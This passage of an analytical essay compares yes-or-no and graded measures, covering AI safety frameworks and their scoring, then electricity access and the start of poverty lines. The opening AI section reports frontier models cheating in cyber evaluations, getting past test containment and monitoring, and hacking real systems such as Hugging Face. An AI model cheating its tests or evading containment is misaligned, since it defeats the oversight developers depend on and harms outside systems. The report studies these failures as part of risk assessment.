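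The case is also evidence that developers do not always release what their thresholds allow. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how the model behaved, at an obvious commercial cost. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Without a published scale, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra was well above OpenAI's standard or only just met it.

### Whether smaller harms count against the frameworks

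OpenAI states that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Nothing at Hugging Face or in the espionage campaign came close to that bar, so these cases do not show that the frameworks failed at their main purpose. A hypothetical cleanup cost of 10 million dollars would be less than a ten-thousandth of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition.

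This defence has merit. Safety staff have limited time, and a framework that required a halt after every hacked account would either stop most research or lose its authority as people worked around it. Companies can deal with lesser harms by other means, such as account bans, security teams and the criminal law, and Anthropic used some of these against the espionage group. A catastrophe framework could also be working well while smaller incidents continued, because nobody could count the disasters it had prevented.

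But some of the protections that failed in July would also be needed in a catastrophe. Containment and monitoring have to work whether a model is looking for test answers or trying to disable a power grid. In its framework's description of the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past containment and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

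Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if containment, monitoring and the emergency response all fail, and a developer believes that each fails independently once in a hundred attempts. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. An incident then leads the developer to revise its estimate for containment and monitoring to one in five each. The chance of all three failing is now

$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{2{,}500}$$

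which is 400 times higher, even though the incident itself did little damage. If the failures have a common cause, such as a company's underestimate of its own model, the true figure could be higher still.

What we can learn from an incident depends on which protections were in use. The July incident is strong evidence about OpenAI's test environment and its monitoring of tests, but weak evidence about the refusals and classifiers on its public products, because these were reduced or absent in that incident. The espionage campaign is better evidence about the protections on a public product, since the attackers were using one, but we can learn little from it about the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons.

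Neither case shows how often such things happen. Incidents come to light because someone detects and discloses them, and nobody outside the companies knows how many test runs passed without trouble. The July incident was not unique. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8 and 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. These rates cover all attempted cheating, most of which may not have involved leaving the test environment. At a rate of 10%, a thousand runs would produce about a hundred attempts, and the number that did any damage outside the test environment would depend on the containment.

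Better reporting could supply the missing figures. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases include investigations of misalignment incidents, which would at least make a developer examine its own near misses. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a draft bill, dated July 13, 2026, that would require developers to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control over a model. Developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was exempt.

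## Checklists, graded scores and expert surveys

Outsiders rarely see how a company applies its framework, but anyone can read the document. Some reviewers check whether each framework contains certain elements, while others grade how well it handles them. Two groups used these methods on the same twelve companies' frameworks at about the same time, so comparing their results shows how much the yes-or-no checklist leaves out.

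### Twelve policies, checked and graded

METR's review of common elements checks twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and protection for model weights. Three elements appear in all twelve policies: safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Of the 108 entries, 89 are "present". METR wrote the review to describe common practice and does not claim to rate quality, so having all nine elements doesn't amount to a good grade.

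In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded AI companies' safety policies against 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. A policy gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, and 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% for one it does. Firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

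The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, is demanding. But a company that matched the best policy on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their peers.

The table pairs six of METR's elements with the nearest graded criteria. The definitions differ, so the match is only approximate.

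| Element | Policies that contain it (METR) | Lowest, median and highest grade (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 of 12 | 10%, 25%, 40% |
| Accountability (graded as risk governance) | 12 of 12 | 7%, 20%, 49% |
| Security of model weights | 11 of 12 | 0%, 28%, 74% |
| Capability thresholds (graded as thresholds described in words) | 9 of 12 | 10%, 25%, 50% |
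| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 of 12 | 0%, 5%, 100% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | 0%, 25%, 50% |

On security, xAI's policy counts as "present" but scores 0%, because it says only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's also counts as "present" and scores 74%, with nearly three pages of detail, including specific encryption standards. Much of the gap on the timing of tests comes from different definitions. METR counts a promise to test before release, whereas Stelling and colleagues look for a regular schedule, so OpenAI, Meta and Amazon count as "present" and still score 0%.

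The checklist and the graded scores agree closely on capability thresholds. The nine policies that METR lists as having these thresholds all score at least 25% for describing them, and the other three score 10%. The checklist therefore works like a low pass mark on the graded scale.

This also holds for the totals. Six policies contain all nine elements, and their scores are 34, 33, 24, 21, 20 and 18%. No policy with fewer elements scores above 18%, and Cohere's has both the fewest elements and the lowest score. The checklist separates weak policies from the rest, but it gives these six the same result even though the highest score among them is almost twice the lowest.

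Grades can also reveal changes that a checklist misses. Google's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI research. Version 3.0 compared progress only with "historical rates", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's grade on how well it defines thresholds. A checklist would show that Google had a threshold both before and after the change.

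### Why every company scores below 25% on risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance below 1% of more than $500 million in economic damage. All twelve companies score below 25% on setting one, but this result depends heavily on how the score is built. If $q$ is the grade for describing the tolerance in words, $p$ for adding probabilities, $f$ for expressing it fully in numbers, and $d$ for the process of choosing it, then

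$$S = 0.8 \times 0.33\,(q+p+f) + 0.2\,d$$

Meta has the highest score, about 22%. It gets 75% for its description in words, 10% for probabilities and nothing for the rest. A company with a perfect description in words and nothing else would get only 26%.

The result therefore means that companies don't say how likely a harm may be before they consider the risk too high, not that they fail to describe the harms they want to prevent. No company scores above 10% on either part that requires numbers. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but doesn't give an acceptable probability. A company might reasonably hesitate to publish an acceptable probability, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. But without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company has started to accept more risk than before.

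Safeguards are easier to measure, since testers can count how often an attack gets past them. Yet no company sets a numerical target, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals succeeding, and none scores above 10% on this criterion.

### Letter grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) earlier proposed grading frameworks on seven criteria, each from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. The rubric breaks these down into 21 indicators, such as whether the framework has safety margins and whether independent experts review it. Alaga and colleagues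 did not grade any real frameworks, but suggested that others do so through surveys, rounds of grading and discussion, or audits with access to confidential information.

They also advised against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, they argued. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, its average would be

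$$\frac{5\times 4 + 2\times 0}{7}\approx 2.9$$

which is nearly a B. They suggested multiplying scores for the three groups of criteria instead, so that a framework with no effectiveness would get zero however well the company documented it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' wider conduct as well as their safety frameworks, and combines these grades into an overall one. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Thresholds count towards the grade for safety frameworks, which combines four indicators. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google a C and Meta a C-, and no other company got more than a D. Readers can't tell from this combined grade whether a company lost marks for vague thresholds or for something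 else.

Letter grades also have cutoffs, so they bring back the problem with thresholds. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is a C+, a grade that starts at 2.3. OpenAI's 2.28 and Google's 2.01 are both a C, although OpenAI is only 0.02 short of a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and the two letters alone don't show whether its score fell a little or a lot. The institute partly solves this by publishing the numbers beside the letters.

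According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. A yes-or-no checklist would show that a company had eliminated a commitment, but not that it had weakened one.

### How much the scores depend on the scorers

Anthropic's narrow lead in the SaferAI study depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic beats OpenAI by 49% to 35% on governance but trails on two of the other three dimensions. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest split equally among the other three, OpenAI would come first. OpenAI would rank above Cohere under any weights, because it scores higher on all four dimensions.

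Different raters may also read the same sentence differently. In the SaferAI study, one researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores, and the team worked through them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how much a separate team's scores would have differed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp.

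Suppose a policy scores 10% on half of its criteria and 25% on the other half, averaging 17.5%. A rater one step more generous on every criterion would give it 25% and 50%, averaging 37.5%, which is higher than any company's actual total. Comparisons between companies graded by the same team are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

The institute's panel has a similar weakness because it is small. If the seven experts' grades count equally, a single expert who lowered a company's grade from a B to a D would reduce its score by about 0.29, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's and Google's scores.

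Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks. This is fair to companies that publish little else, but a company with good practices and a brief policy may score too low, and one that breaks its promises may score too high. They note that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting those results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

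The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time for the previous edition. The answers can fill gaps in the published record, but they are self-reported.

Raters can also have positions of their own. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third, ahead of Meta and Google. Three members of the scoring team had also co-written the proposal that the criteria come from. Even if everyone graded honestly, a framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally fit SaferAI's idea of a good one. The team disclosed its role and published a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so readers can check them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting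 for a human future", but outside experts do the grading.

### What experts want from thresholds

Low grades for existing thresholds don't show what better ones would look like. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people, 268 of them from a network that advises the OECD on AI and the rest AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants came in fairly similar numbers from academia, government, business and civil society.

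| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
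| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts thus favoured several levels over one, but they were less sure how many. They supported one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). For risk between the two, they wanted companies to reduce it further unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90). Yet they were neutral on average (0.02) when asked directly whether there should be two tiers, so the wording of the statements affected their answers.

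Respondents also disagreed about whether capability thresholds should decide if a company pauses development, one of the most divisive questions. Those from business were less keen than the others on having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They were also less worried that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate (0.67 against 1.46).

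Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They did not ask experts whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have implied that they are. The survey also took place before most current frameworks existed. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a record of what has worked, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* also notes.

### Whether a higher score means lower risk

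None of these methods can show whether a company with a higher score poses less risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch dangerous models before release. Their grades are more detailed than a checklist, but they still measure what a policy contains. Someone would have to study the models and the ways they could cause harm to find out whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

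The risk a company poses also depends on how capable its models are. Anthropic's policy scores four times as high as Cohere's, but Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, and not Cohere, among the five companies with the most capable models. Cohere may therefore pose less risk despite its weaker policy. The index has a similar limit. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

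Nobody can settle the question from incidents yet either. OpenAI had the second-highest score in the SaferAI study, and its models later broke into Hugging Face. But a company with stronger models has more opportunities for such incidents, and one with better monitoring may discover more of them. With only twelve companies and no catastrophes so far, there is too little data to separate these effects.

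Audits could at least establish whether companies follow their policies. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded committed the company to an outside review about once a year. That review would check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures had worked. A more direct test would compare the grades with results that outsiders can measure, such as how often independent testers get past each company's safeguards.

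## Electricity access: from connected or not to six tiers of service

Electricity statisticians have a long record of results, which graders of AI frameworks lack. They have tracked a yes-or-no indicator of access for many years, and since 2015 they have also had a graded measure, which surveyors have used in some of the same countries. Comparing the results shows how much the yes-or-no indicator misses and how hard it is to collect better data.

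### The official indicator and its minimum

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goal 7 calls for universal access to affordable, reliable and modern energy by 2030. The official indicator for electricity measures only the "proportion of population with access to electricity", as quoted by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Universal Energy Abundance* points out that the goal doesn't specify how much energy people need.

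The organisations that track the goal therefore had to choose a minimum themselves. The World Bank's Energy Sector Management Assistance Program (ESMAP) calls this minimum Tier 1 in *Access to Electricity*, its chapter of the 2026 progress report on the goal. A Tier 1 supply provides at least 3 watts of power and 12 watt-hours of energy a day, and it works for at least four hours a day, including one in the evening. A 3-watt lamp that runs for four hours a day uses 12 watt-hours a day, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

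By the official indicator, 92% of the world's people had access to electricity in 2024, up from 84% in 2010, and 655 million did not. Between 2010 and 2024, 46 countries reached universal access. In those countries the indicator can't rise any further, and it won't fall even if power cuts become more common, as long as people keep their connections.

Worldwide, the indicator has stalled before reaching its maximum. The access rate rose only from 91.4% in 2022 to 91.9% in 2024, and on current trends it will reach 92.5% by 2030. About 110 million people a year gained access between 2022 and 2024, but the population grew by 95 million a year, so the number without access fell by only 15 million a year. At that pace it would take more than 40 years to reach zero. In sub-Saharan Africa, 563 million people lack electricity, almost the same number as in 2010. The indicator still shows large differences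 between countries, such as Chad, where 13% of people have access, and Cambodia, where 99% do.

The count also depends on who makes it. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025) reports that 730 million people had no access in 2024, 75 million more than in the progress report. The agency doesn't count solar lanterns or the smallest solar home systems as access, though its data sources may also differ. *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the agency's figure for 2025 as 720 million.

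There is a good argument for setting the minimum as low as Tier 1. Among households without access, only 22% can afford the monthly payments for a Tier 1 solar home system, according to ESMAP. Small solar systems are the cheapest option for 398 million people, and supplying them all by 2030 would cost an estimated $21 billion, or about $53 a person. If the minimum were enough power to run a refrigerator, a government that gave a million families their first electric light could not count any of them as having access.

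However, the official data doesn't show whether every household counted as having access gets even a Tier 1 supply, because governments collect it from utilities and household surveys as a yes or no. A home whose grid connection never works in the evening would usually count as having access, although it doesn't meet Tier 1.

### Seven attributes and six tiers

ESMAP's *Beyond Connections* (2015) set out the Multi-Tier Framework (MTF) to replace this single step with a "continuum" of improvement. The framework rates a household's electricity supply from Tier 0 to Tier 5 on seven attributes: capacity, duration, reliability, quality, affordability, legality, and health and safety. The minimums for capacity, duration and reliability rise through the tiers.

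| Minimum for | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3 W | 50 W | 200 W | 800 W | 2,000 W |
| Energy per day | 12 Wh | 200 Wh | 1,000 Wh | 3,400 Wh | 8,200 Wh |
| Hours per day | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 23 |
| Hours per evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | At most 14 interruptions a week | At most 3 a week, under 2 hours in total |

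The graded measure itself contains four yes-or-no indicators, because each of the other four attributes has a single pass mark. For Tier 3 and above, 365 kWh a year must cost less than 5% of the household's income. Tiers 4 and 5 also require that voltage problems don't interfere with appliances, that the household pays its bill to the utility or an authorised seller, and that there have been no accidents and residents don't expect any.

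The tiers correspond roughly to what people can do with the electricity. *Capturing the Multi-Dimensionality of Energy Access*, an earlier note on the method by Bhatia and Angelou, associates Tier 1 with basic lighting and phone charging, Tier 2 with a television and a fan, and Tier 3 with appliances such as washing machines that run for short periods. Tiers 4 and 5 allow heavy or continuous use, such as air conditioning. The same standards apply whether the electricity comes from a solar panel or a power station.

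This changes which projects count as progress. A new power plant that extends supply from six hours a day to sixteen connects no new households, so the access rate stays the same, but under the MTF it can move a whole city up a tier or more.

To get a household's overall tier, surveyors take the lowest tier it reaches on any attribute. If $T_1$ to $T_7$ are the ratings for the seven attributes, then

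$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_7)$$

### A connected home with dark evenings

A hypothetical city household has a grid connection that can deliver 2,500 watts and 10 kWh a day. It has power for 18 hours a day, but for only an hour and a half in the evening, because the utility cuts off the neighbourhood when demand peaks after sunset. There are ten interruptions a week. The voltage is steady, and the electricity is affordable, legal and safe.

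| Attribute | Household's supply | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,500 W and 10 kWh a day | 5 |
| Duration | 18 hours a day (Tier 4), but 1.5 hours per evening (Tier 1) | 1 |
| Reliability | 10 interruptions a week | 4 |
| Quality, affordability, legality, health and safety | Meets all four standards | 5 |
| **Overall** | | **1** |

The official indicator counts this household as having access, just as it counts a household in Norway, but the MTF puts it in Tier 1, the same tier as a household with a solar lamp. If the evening supply dropped to 50 minutes, the MTF would put the household in Tier 0, along with people who have no electricity.

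The rule shows which repair would help. Doubling the line's capacity wouldn't change the household's tier, while restoring four hours of evening supply would raise it to Tier 4. Averaging the seven ratings would give 4.3 and hide the problem. Good capacity at noon can't make up for the lack of light after dark, when the family is at home.

But the rule also discards a lot of information. The family on the grid can run a washing machine at midday, and a household with only a 3-watt solar lamp can't, yet both are in Tier 1. A government that saw only the overall tiers might send both of them a solar panel, even though the first family needs more power stations on its grid, or perhaps a battery.

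Taking the lowest rating also makes the result sensitive to errors. Suppose a household truly qualifies for Tier 5, and for each attribute there is an independent 5% chance that the survey rates it too low. The chance that at least one of the seven ratings is too low is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%$$

so the survey would underrate almost a third of such households. An attribute that the survey rates too high can't offset this, because the lowest rating decides the tier.

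Publishing the separate ratings solves most of these problems, and ESMAP recommended this from the start. Readers can then see that the household's only serious problem is in the evening, but they have to read seven numbers instead of one.

### Adding households together

The framework also has a single score for a whole area, the average tier of its households rescaled to 100. Bhatia and Angelou give the example of an area with 30% of households in Tier 0, 10% each in Tiers 1, 2 and 5, and 20% each in Tiers 3 and 4. The average tier is

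$$0.1\times1 + 0.1\times2 + 0.2\times3 + 0.2\times4 + 0.1\times5 = 2.2$$

which is 44 out of 100. With Tier 1 as the minimum, a yes-or-no indicator would show 70% access. The higher figure is correct, but it says nothing about how far most of these households are from a full supply.

The average tier can hide differences that the yes-or-no indicator shows. If half the households in a region have no electricity and half are in Tier 5, the average is 2.5, the same as in a region split evenly between Tier 2 and Tier 3. The yes-or-no indicator shows 50% access in the first region and 100% in the second. The average also gives every step between tiers equal weight, although going from Tier 4 to Tier 5 adds 4,800 watt-hours a day and going from Tier 0 to Tier 1 adds about 12. The smaller gain may matter more to a family, since it can replace a kerosene lamp.

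### What the surveys found

In March 2026, the World Bank reviewed ten years of results in *The Multi-Tier Framework for Energy Access* (Angelou, Kersey and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 29 surveys in 27 countries between 2016 and 2025. The surveys used standard questionnaires and nationally representative samples, so countries can be compared. The results show a "substantial divergence" between having a physical connection and getting good service. Angelou and colleagues call grid performance a "second-generation" problem, which countries face after they have connected people.

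Small solar systems have given many households their first electricity, but the review finds that entry-level products often keep them in the lower tiers. ESMAP estimates that such systems served 449 million people in 2024, 290 million at Tier 1 and 159 million at Tier 2. About 65% of these people have no access to the grid, and the rest use solar power as a backup. The estimate is based on sales figures and assumed product lifespans, not on checks that all the systems still work.

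Afrobarometer's *Persistent Access and Connectivity Gaps Leave Majority of Africans Without Reliable Power* (2026) reports on a much simpler survey, in which people in 38 African countries described their access to electricity. On average, 72% live in an area with a grid, 60% are connected to it, and 43% have a supply that works most or all of the time. More than a quarter of the people with a connection therefore lack a dependable supply.

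The difference is much larger in some countries. In Sierra Leone, 24% have a connection and 8% have a reliable supply. In Chad, the figures are 16% and 3%. In Zambia, the official access rate was 54% in 2024, but only 4% of people reported a reliable supply. The Zambian figures aren't strictly comparable, because the official rate includes solar power and covers a particular year, but a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain most of the 50-point gap.

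Afrobarometer's question about reliability is subjective, since "most of the time" may mean something different in Tunis than in Lusaka, and it covers only one of the MTF's seven attributes. But this one extra question was enough to separate connected households that say they have power most of the time from those that say they don't.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of people with access rose from about 30% in 2012 to 50% in 2024, according to the IEA. Over the same period, the average consumption of households with access fell by about a quarter, a decline that the access rate does not capture.

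The fall in consumption needs careful reading, because the group of households changed. Suppose that in 2012, 30 households out of 100 had electricity and each used 100 units. By 2024, 20 more have joined. If the original 30 still use 100 units each and the newcomers use 37.5, the average is

$$\frac{30\times100 + 20\times37.5}{50} = 75$$

which is a fall of a quarter even though nobody uses less than before. The agency does find that new customers consume much less than average, even several years after getting access. But it also finds that electricity prices in many countries rose faster than incomes and forced households to cut back. Some of the decline is therefore a real loss for people who already had access, and some is a side effect of connecting poorer people. Total use in the example went up, from 3,000 units to 3,750.

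### What satellites can see

In *Lost in the dark*, Min, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to check electricity use without surveying people. They found that at least 1.18 billion people in developing countries live in places with no statistical sign of electricity use, about 60% more than the official count of 733 million people without access.

The University of Michigan's *More than one billion people worldwide live in energy poverty* (2024) explains how the researchers analysed images of 115 countries from almost 3,000 nights. One dark image proves little, since clouds or a power cut could be the cause. But over thousands of nights, they could compare the light from each settlement with the background light in similar uninhabited places. If they couldn't tell the two apart statistically, they classed the settlement as energy poor. They then used census data to estimate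 how many people lived in those settlements.

The official figure comes from data on households, whereas the satellite figure is based on how much light each settlement as a whole sends into the sky. The difference of 447 million is therefore not the number of people who have a connection they can't use. Two hypothetical villages of 1,000 people each show how the two measures differ.

| Village | No official access | No visible electricity use |
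|---|---|---|
| Brightly lit; 200 people have no connection | 200 | 0 |
| Dark; 400 people have small solar systems | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 800 | 1,000 |

The totals differ by 200. In the dark village, 400 people have official access but no visible use, while 200 people in the lit village have no access but live among neighbours whose lights show. These two groups partly offset each other in the totals, so the difference doesn't measure either one.

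Some people in dark settlements use electricity. A 3-watt lamp indoors meets the Tier 1 standard for power but would probably be invisible from space. The satellite figure is therefore closer to a count of people whose communities use too little electricity to detect from space than to a corrected count of people without access. These communities may have no connection, have power that is usually off or be unable to afford it.

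The satellite measure is also a yes-or-no indicator with a low threshold. A settlement passes if its light stands out from the background, even if it has power cuts every day. The project behind the study, the University of Michigan's *High Resolution Electricity Access*, separately reports that 3.5 billion people have unreliable or poor-quality connections, nearly five times the 733 million without access.

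Other satellite work also shows that a connection often isn't enough. Falchetta, Pachauri and colleagues (2020) combined satellite images of night-time light with maps of population and settlements in sub-Saharan Africa. They found that consumption and reliability were largely inadequate even in areas with formal access, and warned that inequalities may persist if governments aim only at new connections.

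Satellites can cover every settlement every night, so they avoid the long gaps between surveys, but they can't measure voltage, price or safety. The International Energy Agency has started to use satellites alongside other sources. Øvrebø reports that the agency's data for 2025 are the first to include images of night-time light.

### Where the graded measure fell short

A decade after the MTF appeared, the headline number is still the percentage of people with access. Onyango (2026) writes in *How Can Energy Improve Lives?* that the UN goal's two indicators of universal access, one for electricity and one for cooking fuels, measure only whether people have access. The World Resources Institute, which published the commentary, wants global tracking to include affordability, reliability, adequacy and effects on development.

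Cost is a large part of the explanation. Before the framework was complete, Bhatia and Angelou warned that the surveys would be expensive, take months and need repeating every few years, and that governments might prefer to spend the money on electricity itself. ESMAP now reports that the surveys have small samples, take a long time to prepare and happen only sporadically, mostly with donors' money.

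The World Bank's review covers 29 surveys in 27 countries, so at most two countries can have been surveyed twice. Ethiopia was surveyed in 2017 and 2025, and Rwanda in 2016 and 2022. In Ethiopia, access rose from 36% to 46% among the poorest fifth of households and slipped from 81% to 78% among the richest fifth. But a minister who wanted to know whether a policy had worked would have waited eight years for these results, whereas the official access rate comes out every year for nearly every country.

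Small samples also limit what a survey can show about particular places. A national survey may be accurate for the whole country but include only a few dozen households from one district, too few to compare districts or find the neighbourhoods with the worst supply.

The fixed thresholds have also become outdated. Solar systems with Tier 1 capacity can now run appliances that once needed Tier 2, according to ESMAP, which wants to update the thresholds. A household could get a low-power television without moving up a tier. Changing the thresholds would fix this but make new results harder to compare with the few existing ones.

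More detail doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Energy for Growth Hub's *3 ways the Multi Tier Framework could better capture the nature* (2025) describes how the MTF misclassifies connections in the informal settlements of Kampala, Uganda. Most residents there share a meter and pay a landlord, a neighbour or a local electrician. The MTF counts these connections as formal, the same as a household with its own meter and account, although the person residents pay may control both the price and the supply.

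The other error concerns safety, which the MTF measures by serious or fatal accidents. Many residents know that their wiring is dangerous and avoid appliances that draw a lot of power. As a result, there are few accidents, and the dangerous connection passes as safe. Both errors involve attributes with a single pass mark, and both overstate access in much the same way as the yes-or-no indicator does.

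Despite these failures, governments now routinely use the framework's tiers to set targets for household access. According to Angelou and colleagues, governments have also used the surveys to reform subsidies, design loans for customers and plan where to build grids or promote solar power. Their paper is the World Bank's review of its own framework, so an independent study of whether those decisions improved people's electricity supply would be stronger evidence.

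### The World Bank's scorecard

The World Bank also needs to measure what its own projects achieve. Moss, in *What the new World Bank scorecard gets right about income poverty*, describes three counts in its scorecard:

- people who gain access through connections that Bank projects provide directly;
- people who gain access according to a model of the connections its projects make possible;
- people whose access improves, based on a model of how much more electricity households use.

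The improvement count uses the Multi-Tier Framework (MTF) and includes a household when its estimated consumption rises from one tier to the next, so the Bank gets credit for better service to people who already had a connection. Moss likes the framework in principle but considers it far too expensive to track regularly. Estimating consumption with a model avoids the need for constant surveys.

The model keeps some of the problems of a threshold. Tier 2 runs from 200 to 1,000 watt-hours a day, so a household that goes from 190 to 210 moves up a tier, while one that goes from 210 to 950 doesn't, although its gain is 37 times as large. A count of households that move up would also need a count of those that move down, since the International Energy Agency found that rising prices had forced some African households to use less electricity.

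### Simpler ways to measure more than a connection

The cheapest reform is to add a few of the MTF's questions to surveys that governments already run. Both ESMAP and the World Bank's review recommend this. It would produce regular data with larger samples and make governments less dependent on donors. The data would be less detailed, but Afrobarometer's results suggest that a question about how often the power works captures a good deal of what the access rate misses.

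Another option is to measure the supply and the household's situation separately. The MTF scores affordability on the same scale as watts and hours, so a household with an excellent supply it can't afford gets the same Tier 2 rating as one with a weak supply at a fair price. The first household needs lower prices or a higher income, and the second needs a better grid or a larger solar system. Separate measures of what the supply makes possible and what the household can afford to do with it would make this difference obvious.

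The 2015 framework already contains much of what this would require, with separate scales for the supply, for the services people get from their appliances, and for consumption. ESMAP notes that a household can own appliances despite a poor supply, or have a good supply and be unable to afford appliances. For example, mini-grids, which serve a village or a small town, can offer Tier 5 power around the clock, but most of their customers are in Tier 3 or 4 because they can't pay for more.

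One measure of access can improve while another worsens, as when a country improves its grid but prices rise, and then there is no single answer to whether access has improved. Separate measures help a government choose between grid repairs and subsidies, but the lack of a single answer is a drawback for an international target.

A third approach, the Modern Energy Minimum, keeps a single threshold but sets it much higher, at 1,000 kWh per person a year. Of this, 300 kWh is for use at home and 700 kWh is for the rest of the economy, such as factories, shops and hospitals. For a family of five, the household part comes to 1,500 kWh a year. That falls in Tier 4, which starts at about 1,240 kWh, and is more than 300 times what a Tier 1 lamp uses.

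Including the rest of the economy addresses a weakness of household measures. People earn their living mainly in businesses and on farms, and ESMAP acknowledges that a higher household tier doesn't automatically bring higher incomes or more jobs. Onyango points out that a clinic with frequent power cuts can't perform surgery, however many nearby homes are connected. The Modern Energy Minimum is also easy to track, because it requires only a country's total electricity consumption and population.

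But an average doesn't show how consumption is distributed. Suppose a country of 10 million people uses 6 billion kWh a year, or 600 kWh each. A new aluminium smelter that used 4 billion kWh a year would raise the average to 1,000, and the country would meet the minimum even if no household used any more electricity. Consumption is also an imperfect measure of what people get from electricity. A family that replaces an old refrigerator with an efficient one uses less electricity but is no worse off. ESMAP raises this problem with consumption measures in general.

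A higher line would distinguish between many of the countries that now all have 100% access, but eventually they would all reach that line too. It would also miss early progress in the poorest countries. Going from no electricity to a lamp and a phone charger adds less than 5 kWh a year per household, which is too little to notice in an average measured against 1,000 kWh. The access rate captures that first step and the Modern Energy Minimum captures the much longer rise in consumption after it, so both are needed to show progress.

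## Poverty lines: what one low line hid

Adding a second line is much easier for poverty than for electricity. Once a survey has recorded how much people consume, statisticians can compare the answers with any number of lines, whereas a higher electricity threshold requires asking about power cuts or voltage as well. Even so, the World Bank set its low line in 1990 and added two higher ones only in 2017, according to *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty*.

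### From one dollar to three

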